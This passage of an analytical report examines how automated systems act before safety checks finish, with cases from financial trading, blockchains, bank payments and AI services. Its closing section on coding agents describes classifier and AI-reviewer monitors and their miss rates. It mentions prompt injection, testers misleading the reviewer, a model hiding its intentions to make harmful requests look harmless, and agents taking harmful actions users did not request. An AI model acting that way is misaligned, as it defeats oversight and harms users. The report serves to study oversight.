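Aite Group, the source of the figure in Spicer's headline, estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading in 2009, up from 9% in 2005. Sponsored access of both kinds made up half of all trading, so the filtered kind accounted for about 12%, and its share had grown only slightly in four years. On these figures, nearly all the growth in sponsored access was in the kind without the broker's checks. Speed was probably not the only reason, because naked access was also cheaper.

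The estimate is hard to verify. Aite combined information from trading venues, brokers, technology vendors and trading firms with its own estimates, and published the results in a report for paying clients, Lee's *Land of Sponsored Access* (2009). The SEC repeated the 38% in its rule proposal, but took it from a newspaper article about the same report. The proposal also quotes a Nasdaq executive who said in early 2009 that sponsored access might account for more than 15% of that exchange's volume. That figure covers both kinds of access on a single exchange, and is hard to reconcile with Aite's 50% unless sponsored access was much more common elsewhere. Naked access was clearly a large business by 2009, but its share could have been well below 38%.

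Some of this trading was still checked. According to Lee, users of naked access said they ran their own sophisticated risk checks, within limits the broker had set in advance, and that brokers investigated them thoroughly before letting them trade. The exchange also had checks, and it sent out "drop copies", records of completed trades that let the broker follow a customer's risk. If all this worked, another set of checks at the broker would have added delay but little safety. Users also argued that sponsored access helped them compete with large brokers that earned volume discounts from the exchanges, but filtered access would have done that too.

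Their best argument was about false alarms. Lee warns that filters can wrongly flag a significant share of orders from strategies that post many limit orders and then cancel them. A filter that counts every open order as if it will trade could put a market maker over its credit limit, even though the market maker expects to cancel most of them within seconds. A false alarm can be dangerous if it blocks an order the firm needs to offset a position it has just taken on. Lee concludes that simple filters work well for catching typing errors, and that high-frequency trading also needs real-time monitoring.

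Drop copies arrive after the trade, which weakened the users' case. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Even a prompt warning may not help. In 2009, a broker trading through Southwest Securities, another broker, went far over its credit limits. An exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but Southwest failed to respond in time. The trading continued until the end of the day, and Southwest announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million.

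### MF Global and the missing limit

In February 2008 an employee of the futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million of the firm's money in a single night and morning. The Chicago Fed wrote in a 2010 letter, citing a newspaper report, that MF Global had removed trade limits to make trading faster. *MF Global sacrificed risk protection for speed, CEO says* (2008) reports that two days after the loss, the firm's chief executive, Kevin Davis, said it had deliberately switched off controls on its internal terminals because they slowed down brokers who were taking several telephone orders at once.

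*In the Matter of MF Global Inc*, published in December 2009 by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gives a fuller account of the night. The employee, a broker in Memphis, started selling wheat futures from home on the evening of 26 February for a personal account that was $3,004 overdrawn. By six the next morning the account was short 16,174 contracts, a bet that the price of wheat would fall. The price rose by the most the exchange allowed in a day. MF Global had people monitoring risk overnight in New York, Singapore and London, but none of them noticed. Its risk department found the position at 10:40 and cut off the broker's access at 11:18, after most of the loss had occurred.

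A warning came a month earlier, when the same broker made 1,594 round-trip trades overnight with about $400 in the account. The broker's supervisor objected to the volume by email but did not report it to the compliance department. The supervisor had lent the broker money to trade with, and the broker was repaying it from commissions on those trades.

The CFTC does not mention speed. It found that the terminal had a position limit, which MF Global had set up wrongly and failed to test but believed was working. This is hard to reconcile with a deliberate decision to switch controls off, although some managers may have made that decision without others knowing. Davis had little reason to invent an explanation that made the firm look worse, but spoke within days of the loss, whereas the CFTC had almost two years to investigate. MF Global settled without admitting or denying the findings.

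Even if Davis was right, the pressure was on brokers with several customers on the telephone to handle more work per hour, which is different from a latency race. MF Global had to pay the entire loss because the employee could not, so it did not drop the check to pass the risk to somebody else. It more likely underestimated the risk. After the loss, the firm put the controls on all its internal terminals, apparently finding the delay acceptable.

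### What firms told the Chicago Fed

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on more than 30 interviews with technology vendors, brokers, exchanges, clearinghouses and proprietary trading firms, which trade their own money. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did this to reduce latency. This is good evidence of motive because the firms volunteered it, even though admitting to weaker controls reflected poorly on them. It is also close to what the model predicts, since the firms reduced their checks without eliminating them.

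Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange to stop bad orders from their customers, and technology vendors told the researchers that some brokers might be leaving out limits to win business. Clark and Ranjan (2011), in *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, report from the same project that some trading firms also had no pre-trade checks on their own systems and relied on the exchange instead.

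The exchanges could replace only some of these checks. All five that Clark and Ranjan studied limited the size of an order and the rate at which a firm could send messages. Only one offered limits on the position a firm could build up during the day, and those were optional. Only one limited the dollar value that a firm could trade. Share and options exchanges had a reason to leave such limits out, because a firm that sells heavily on one exchange may be buying the same amount on another. The firm's broker may be able to see both trades, but not if the firm spreads its business among several brokers. If a broker relies on an exchange for its credit check, there may therefore be no credit check.

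Speed does not explain every weak check. Staff at one exchange said most market makers set their own limits so loosely that the limits gave no protection. A computer takes as long to compare an order with a loose limit as with a tight one, so these firms saved no time by loosening them. They may have been trying to avoid the false alarms that users of naked access complained about.

Errant algorithms, trading programs that behave in ways their owners did not intend, turned out to be common. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange had experienced at least one. How often they occurred varied a great deal, partly because the exchanges had no standard definition:

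| Exchange | What its staff told Clark and Ranjan |
|---|---|
| A | Extremely infrequent |
| B | None since 2008, when an algorithm traded with itself 10,000 times; one or two erroneous trades a day |
| C | A few a year, detectable only if they move the price sharply |
| D | Errant algorithms or clearly erroneous trades every day in thinly traded options |
| E | Could not give a figure |

Exchange C's answer suggests that the true number was higher, because its staff had heard of algorithms that slowly built up unwanted positions but could not easily detect them.

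The interviews cannot show that thinner checks caused these errors, because the researchers found no clear pattern in the causes and did not measure whether lightly checked strategies went wrong more often than others. Some errors had more to do with hurried releases. A few firms altered old code and put it into use within minutes. One firm added pre-trade checks after an algorithm ran out of control, then had a second runaway algorithm because the fix for the first introduced a new bug.

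The sample was also small, with only nine proprietary trading firms, so "two-thirds" means six of them. *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012), the companion paper on brokers, covers five firms. Neither sample was random, so the study shows that some firms reduced their checks for speed, but not how common this was across the industry. The Chicago Fed also did not estimate how much time the missing checks saved.

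People at every level of the business told the researchers that they wanted regulators to set standards for risk controls and make sure firms followed them. This fits the two-firm example, where both firms gain from a compulsory check, but the people who said this may just have wanted clearer guidance.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital ran the best-known example of an automated trading system that nobody stopped in time. In 2012 the firm handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

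The fault began in software called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending a series of smaller orders to the market. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the program when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the system without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move left the program with no signal to stop sending orders.

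In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A technician copied the new code to the servers that sent orders to the market but missed one of the eight. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

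At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven of them reached Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When trading began, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which sent new orders continuously.

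Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

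Knight lacked some of the limits that could have stopped this sooner, and the ones it had did not block the orders. It had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those coming in. Its price cap did not cover these 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit did not stop the firm from trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped trading almost immediately.

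Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw positions building up when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring program did not display the limits or raise an alarm when the firm exceeded them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Checking trades after they happen is of little use when a program makes nearly 1,500 of them a second.

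The case is strong evidence that a fast system needs automatic limits, but poor evidence that competition for speed removes them. The counter came closest to being a removed check, but the SEC found that Knight had disabled it inadvertently while reusing it for another application. The SEC also concluded that a second look at the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have averted the disaster. Neither would have slowed any order. The Chicago Fed's suggestions for containing the loss include a "kill switch" to halt trading and a cap on daily losses, both of which can work after orders have been sent. Knight already had automatic loss limits on some strategies in one of its trading groups.

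Speed may still have played some part. Checking every outgoing order against the customer's original would have added latency, so Knight could have left that control out. Knight may also have rushed its code, because the SEC approved the stock exchange's new programme on 3 July, less than a month before it began. The SEC's findings do not support either explanation, but they mainly concern whether Knight had the controls that the law by then required, and include little about why it lacked them. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's announcement (2013).

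Knight's earlier behaviour suggests neglect more than haste. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate real quotes on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

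## When do automated systems act first and verify afterwards?

An automated system can save time by acting first and checking during or after the action. Some trading firms start sending an order before they have decided to trade, and some trade on unconfirmed headlines. Bitcoin miners have built on blocks they had not validated, and some of the intermediaries that pass blocks to Ethereum's validators forward them untested. Banks in the EU no longer compare the names on each instant payment with the EU's lists of frozen assets, though because of a legal deadline rather than competition. The damage from late checks has ranged from a few wasted network messages to a sudden swing in the whole US stock market.

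### Sending an order before deciding to trade

A trading firm normally reads a price update, decides what to do and then sends an order. The fastest firms overlap these steps. An order travels over the network as a stream of bits, and the first bits are the same whatever the firm decides. The firm can therefore start sending after seeing only the beginning of a price update, or when it merely expects one, and read the rest while the order is going out. It then completes the order if the update justifies a trade, and otherwise makes sure the order never takes effect.

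The German derivatives exchange Eurex calls this speculative triggering. Lariviere, Hosman and colleagues call it optimistic messaging in *Message processing protocol which mitigates optimistic messaging behavior* (2022), a patent that CME applied for in 2017. Their system disconnects a sender if the generic part of an order arrives before any of the part that depends on the news.

The time saved is tiny, since each byte takes 0.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. But a few bytes can decide a race because of how the exchange's network forwards messages. Deutsche Börse (2021), which owns Eurex, explained that its switches start forwarding a message before all of it has arrived, and that the first bytes reserve a place on the path to the next switch. A firm that starts sending early keeps that place even though it decides later.

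No trade can happen until the order is complete, so the firm still decides before the trade. But it starts sending the order over the exchange's network before deciding, which leaves the exchange with messages nobody wants. CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026) describes several ways a firm can dispose of them. It can stop partway, so that the exchange's equipment discards the fragment, or spoil the checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data. It can redirect the message to an address that does not accept orders. It can also complete the order in a form that will almost certainly not trade, such as an offer to buy that is far below the market price and expires at once.

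CME forbids all of these. Its rule against recklessly sending messages that could disrupt the exchange took effect in August 2020.

The only penalty that CME has published in detail was small and came years after the conduct. According to FX News Group's *CME Group fines Liger Investments for alleged rule violations*, Liger sent incomplete orders for stock-index futures between September 2020 and June 2021. It had discussed the new rule at length with CME's regulatory staff and believed its method complied. CME's disciplinary panel found that the incomplete orders could have disrupted the exchange in some circumstances but had not. Liger stopped when CME issued clearer guidance in 2021, and in September 2025 it settled for $50,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

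CME also removes the advantage directly. When an order arrives in more than one piece, CME Group's *CME Globex Market Segment Gateway Safeguards* add at least three microseconds of processing. That is a very long delay when firms compete over single nanoseconds, and a rival's complete order can overtake the split one in that time. CME disconnects firms that send too many split messages.

Eurex chose to contain speculative triggering instead of banning it. In its *Introduction of a framework to confine Speculative Triggering* (2020), the exchange created "discard" addresses, and the first switch throws away anything sent to them. Its chief operating officer, Jonas Ullmann, compares them to a trash bin in Global Trading's *The need for speed*. A message's header contains a checksum that goes out before the destination address, so Eurex gave each gateway a discard address that produces the same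 checksum as the gateway's real address. A firm can then start sending a message and choose between the two addresses only when it sends the address.

Eurex also began to label its price updates, so that a firm can tell from the header whether an update reports a trade or a change in the spread, which makes its check faster and reduces the need to guess. The labels and discard addresses came into use in July 2020, as Eurex's *Framework to confine Speculative Triggering* (2020) had announced. Finally, Eurex capped messages per connection. The cap in Eurex (2026) is 30,000 a second and 600,000 a minute.

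### The dispute over Eurex's limits

The French trading firm Mosaic Finance says competitors evaded the cap. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* describes the allegation that some firms sent millions of fragments a second, each too short to count as a full message. When a real price update came, they allegedly used the latest fragment as the start of an order.

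Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that Mosaic's laboratory tests showed a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds, the time needed to send the eight bytes that open every message on such a network. Mosaic, which says it lost money to the practice, estimated that the gain made a firm four times as likely to be first and that the practice may have cost other participants up to €100 million. Eurex rejected the allegations, and a German court dismissed Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without deciding whether the allegations were true.

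Eurex (2025) confirmed that it let firms send custom signal patterns to reduce latency and had set no specific limit on them. Since 20 April 2026 the patterns have counted towards the cap. Traders told Global Trading that this amounted to a ban, while Eurex said it had only extended an existing limit.

There is also evidence that at least one firm held back. Vincent Akkermans, a developer at the trading firm Optiver until 2018, told Global Trading that his colleagues knew they could spoil a message at the last moment but considered it against the rules.

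Other exchanges have since agreed with CME. Global Trading reported in early 2026 that the New York Stock Exchange, Hong Kong's exchange and the American exchange Cboe had all clarified that they prohibit corrupted messages. The SEC's *Suspension of and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026) then suspended Cboe's rule. The rule covers 11 kinds of conduct, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, so the suspension does not show that the SEC objected to the ban on corrupted messages.

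CME extended its own ban to expressly cover fragments that a firm sends in advance to reserve a place on the network. CME's notice set an effective date of 13 August 2026, subject to regulatory review. Firms had kept finding new ways to start early, and each required a new rule.

### Trading on unconfirmed headlines

A firm that trades on false news takes a larger risk, because its trade is final before anyone has checked the story. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% within minutes, a paper loss of roughly $136 billion, and recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the report. Anyone who sold near the bottom lost money to the buyers. Some sellers were probably people, since they also had time to read the post and react.

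On Monday 7 April 2025, during a steep fall in share prices, posts on X claimed that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett had not said this in the television interview that apparently prompted the claim. News organizations repeated it, and the S&P 500 swung from a heavy loss to a gain before the White House called the story false. Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, and the index closed above Monday's peak, so buyers who had acted on the false report and held on were in profit.

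Different checks would have caught the two stories. The 2013 post came from the agency's real account, so a program that verified only the source would have accepted it. The 2025 claim would have failed a comparison with the original interview. Faster access to genuine posts does not solve either problem, but Techdirt reported in July 2026 that Trump Media planned to sell quicker delivery of posts from the ten most influential accounts on its social network.

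Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault's *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2018) models the choice between acting on a rough signal now and a more accurate one later. Filtering out noise takes time, so traders who do it act after others have moved the price. They can profit by correcting the price if the rough signal was wrong, but little profit remains if it was right. Cheaper rough signals can therefore make checking less profitable, so that fewer traders pay for it. In the long run, prices may then contain less information, even though they react sooner.

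### Bitcoin miners and the invalid blocks of July 2015

Bitcoin records payments in blocks, each referring to the one before. Miners compete to add the next block by running a vast number of calculations, and in 2015 the winner received 25 bitcoins. A miner that hears of a new block is supposed to download it and check that every payment follows the rules before building on it. Until the check is finished, the miner is either idle or working on a block that is probably too late to win.

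Blocks appear about every ten minutes, so each second of delay wastes around one six-hundredth of a miner's work. Some mining pools, groups of miners that share their rewards, avoided the delay by starting on the next block as soon as they learned the identifier of the latest one.

On 4 July 2015 a stricter Bitcoin rule on the format of digital signatures came into force, after miners had signalled support for it in 95% of recent blocks. A small miner that had not updated its software soon produced an invalid block. This was expected, and should have cost only that miner its reward. But miners with about half the network's computing power were building on blocks without fully validating them, according to a warning Bitcoin.org published at the time. These miners extended the invalid chain to six blocks before the valid one overtook it. A second invalid chain, of three blocks, followed the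 next day.

The miners bore the direct loss, which Bitcoin.org put at more than $50,000. Users of simple wallets, which do not validate blocks themselves, risked losing payments that had looked confirmed. Bitcoin.org advised them to wait for 30 more confirmations than usual.

A rough calculation shows why a pool might accept such losses. A pool with a fifth of the computing power finds about 200 blocks a week. If skipping validation saves it three seconds on each block, it finds half a per cent more, or one extra block a week. Losing four blocks in an accident would then wipe out only a month's gains. The pool can also rely on other miners to reject invalid blocks. The larger the share of miners that do so, the sooner the valid chain overtakes the invalid one, but if nobody validated, nothing would stop the invalid chain from growing.

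### Ethereum relays and the builder's deposit

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. The network picks a validator to propose each one, but most validators use a ready-made block from a specialist called a builder. The validator has to commit to the block before seeing its contents, so an intermediary called a relay simulates all the transactions to confirm that the block is valid and pays what the builder promised. If the relay lets a bad block through, the validator loses its turn and the income from it.

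Simulation takes only a fraction of a second, but builders want to submit as late as possible because a later block can reflect newer prices elsewhere. In 2023 the operators of the ultra sound relay introduced optimistic relaying. A builder leaves a deposit with the relay, which then accepts any bid from that builder worth no more than the deposit and simulates the block afterwards. If a block fails, the relay goes back to simulating that builder's blocks before accepting its bids. If the failure made a validator miss its turn, the deposit compensates the validator.

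Unlike the trading examples, this arrangement limits the loss in advance. But it covers only the validator. Users whose transactions have to wait for the next block receive nothing, and a fault in one large builder's software could spoil several blocks before the relay reacts.

EIP-7732, a proposal that Ethereum's developers selected in 2025 for a later upgrade, would build a similar arrangement into the network's rules. Builders would put up a stake, and validators could agree on a block before anyone had executed its transactions. The proposer would receive the promised payment from the builder's stake even if the builder never delivered. An invalid set of transactions would have no effect. Every validator would check later, so no relay would gain an advantage by checking later.

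### Ten seconds for a bank payment

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in 2024, requires instant payments to arrive within ten seconds at any hour. Banks in the euro area have had to accept these payments since January 2025 and let customers send them since October 2025. Many banks used to check the payer's and recipient's names against sanctions lists during each payment. A person had to investigate each possible match, which usually took far longer than ten seconds, and most matches were innocent people with similar names. Banks therefore rejected many legitimate instant payments.

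The regulation replaced this with a check on customers. At least once a day, and immediately after any new listing takes effect, each bank must compare its own customers with the EU's lists of people and organizations whose assets are frozen. It must not repeat that comparison during an instant payment. The rule does not cover other duties, such as those against money laundering.

A bank gains little by completing a payment in three seconds instead of eight, so competition cannot explain the change. A fixed deadline is enough to displace any check that takes longer. But once a check fits within the ten-second deadline, a bank has no reason to make it faster, whereas a trading firm can always gain from being a little faster than its competitors.

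Lawmakers could also decide what would replace the old check. They set large fines for banks that fail to screen their customers, and they added a new blocking check in which the payer's bank must tell the payer whether the recipient's name matches the account number before the payer authorizes the payment. The ten seconds start only afterwards. The main remaining gap is between a new sanctions listing and the bank's next screening, when a newly sanctioned customer could send money that the bank cannot call back.

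### When can a check safely wait?

Postponing a check is tolerable when the action can be reversed, the possible loss has a known limit, and whoever acts early has already put up enough money to cover it. If D is the most damage that can occur before the late check takes effect, r is the share of it that can be undone, and C is the deposit, other people are protected when

C ≥ (1 − r) × D

A firm with £3 million in capital cannot cover a £10 million loss, but it can cover the loss if a monitor halts the faulty program early enough to limit it to £1 million. A check made after the program acts therefore also gives the firm a stronger reason to be careful, if the check is fast enough. A deposit is safer than a legal claim on the firm's capital, because the capital may be gone by the time anyone makes the claim.

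Optimistic relaying comes closest to meeting the condition, at least for validators. A single order fragment does little harm, but the firms that send fragments put up no money towards the cost of a disruption. A trade on a false headline meets none of the three requirements: the sale is final, the price can fall a long way before a denial arrives, and the traders who move the price owe nothing to other investors who sell in the panic. Actions outside finance can be just as hard to reverse, as when an AI service shows a reader the answer while its safety filter is still running.

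## Has the demand for speed moved checks in AI services and agents?

AI companies now run some checks while a system is already acting, and have moved others from people to software. In most of the documented cases, the reason was that users disliked waiting or that there were more actions than a person could examine one by one, not that anyone was trying to act before a rival. Some checks also survived because engineers greatly reduced the computation they required.

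### Why a filter delays streamed text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chat service can hold the answer until it is complete, which may take several seconds, or stream it by sending each token as soon as the model produces it. With streaming, the first words appear much earlier, though the model doesn't finish any sooner. According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, streaming has become essential to modern applications.

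A filter that looks for violent or copyrighted text can't tell much from one token. The service therefore holds back a stretch of text, called a buffer, and releases it once it passes the filter. A long buffer gives the filter more context and requires fewer checks, but the first words arrive later. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs four seconds to fill a buffer of 200 tokens, the default size in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, uses a much shorter default of 50 characters for its agents (*StreamingConfigurations*, 2026).

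Customers noticed the delay early. In May 2023, a user complained on a Microsoft forum that text from Microsoft's service arrived a line at a time, while OpenAI's own service streamed properly (中秋 陆, 2023, *problem with streaming chat api*). Another user suspected the content filter and suggested applying to have it turned off.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a less drastic option that the company now offers. By default, the service still holds text until the filter has passed it. If a customer chooses the "Asynchronous Filter", the service sends each token at once while the filter runs in the background, and stops the stream when the filter finds a violation. Microsoft guarantees that this happens within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 words. In its example, a user requests the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter flags a passage of almost 1,000 characters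 that the service has already sent.

Microsoft warns that the asynchronous filter may let readers see harmful text that the default would have stopped, and it recommends that the customer's software remove flagged passages from the screen. The customer may also lose Microsoft's promise to defend it against copyright claims. In terms of the earlier model, a customer that postpones this check takes on a larger share of any loss. Microsoft suggests the default for public chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal programming tools.

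Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, offers the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in asynchronous mode, users may see inappropriate text before it has been scanned. This mode also can't mask sensitive information, such as phone numbers, because masking has to happen before anyone reads the text.

Both companies make the blocking check the default. By contrast, when a developer turns on streaming with output checks, NVIDIA's toolkit defaults to sending each stretch of text before checking it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the guide to a library of ready-made checks, labels streaming "Fast but Less Safe", and the library leaves it off unless the developer turns it on.

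A chatbot that answers half a second after a competitor's still gets to answer, so these services aren't in a latency race. The clearest evidence of motive is AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, which lists the asynchronous filter as a remedy for text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. A slow service may lose customers over time, so competition could matter indirectly, but no study has separated its effect from that of impatient users. The published guides also don't show how many customers have switched to the asynchronous filter.

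### Checks that run alongside the model

A late check matters more when an AI system can act as well as write. An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that might search a file, send a message or cancel an order. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an "input guardrail" checks the user's request and by default runs at the same time as the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails* notes that the agent may already have used tools by the time the check finds a problem. This does much more harm if the tool cancelled an order than if it looked up the weather.

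Developers can make the check finish before the agent starts, which OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. They can also attach a blocking check to a particular tool, or pause the agent until a person approves the action. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the action if the reviewer doesn't respond in time.

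OpenAI has measured how long one of its ready-made checks takes, using 4,000 conversations, half of which the check should have flagged:

| Model that runs the check | Median delay | Delay exceeded in 5% of cases | Bad conversations caught if at most 1% of good ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 1.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 100% |
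| GPT-5 mini | 7.1 seconds | 11.6 seconds | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 7.4 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 99.7% |

The default model is the fastest, but it is far less accurate than GPT-4.1. The 0% understates its performance, since it can catch 90% of the bad conversations if the developer accepts false alarms on about 3% of the good ones. But at that setting, most of its alarms would be false on a service where nearly every conversation is harmless. OpenAI may have chosen the smaller model for its price as much as its speed.

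Running the check in parallel hides this delay only if the model takes longer than the check. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for evaluating such checks, so results for other products are hard to compare with these.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. A bad command can delete months of work or publish a password, so both companies originally relied on the user to approve risky steps. Claude Code needed approval before running a command or changing a file. Codex worked freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needed approval to do anything outside it.

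An approval prompt is a blocking check whose delay depends on how quickly the user responds. If the user has gone to lunch, the agent does nothing until they come back. A busy agent can also produce dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since most commands deserve approval. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention when a prompt is rare and the decision matters.

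Anthropic tested how closely people attend to approval prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They weren't competing with anyone, so the fall in refusals looks like fatigue.

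Many users avoid the approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, reports that among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority had approved such broad classes of command that the sandbox no longer restricted much.

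Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how user oversight changes with experience among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), and experienced users did so in about 9%.

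Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have replaced approval with active monitoring. This is plausible, but users often interrupt for reasons other than safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who persist for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. A user who is watching can stop a long task that has gone wrong, but probably can't stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

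The longest turns are also getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's releases of better models, so growing trust and more ambitious projects probably explain part of it.

The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement may be lower.

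### Handing approval to software

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by giving the approval decision to another AI model. In OpenAI's version, Auto-review, a separate agent judges any action that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would all have interrupted somebody under the old system. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the coding agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to consult the user in three.

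The reviewer refused 90.3% of test actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. It also refused 99.3% of actions of three serious kinds caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers were able to mislead the reviewer. The reviewer does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox, and a model that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

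Anthropic's version, auto mode, sorts actions by how much damage they could do. Reading a file needs no approval. Edits inside the project also skip the check because programmers can review and undo them later. Postponing review in this way is sensible and avoids delaying routine work. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that labels them safe or unsafe. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

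| Test in Anthropic's first report | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms, but more of the dangerous actions get through. Customers of American stockbrokers complained similarly about false alarms when defending naked access. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

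Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip approval, and was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully read every prompt. In August 2026 it began making auto mode the default anyway, saying that few people read that carefully. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that the classifier works better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still missed 11%.

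Evidence from real use is weaker but suggests the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

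In terms of the earlier model, the typical user was dropping a check that took a lot of attention and rarely caught anything. The classifier that replaces it in auto mode is faster and, on this evidence, catches more. The change would be a loss mainly for careful reviewers, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to return to manual approval.

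Time mattered for AI agents because users wanted to stop clicking to approve actions and to leave an agent working overnight, not because another agent might act first. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same pressure to get more work done per hour, writing of a team of agents that cannot halt every few minutes to wait for permission.

### Can people keep up with code written by AI?

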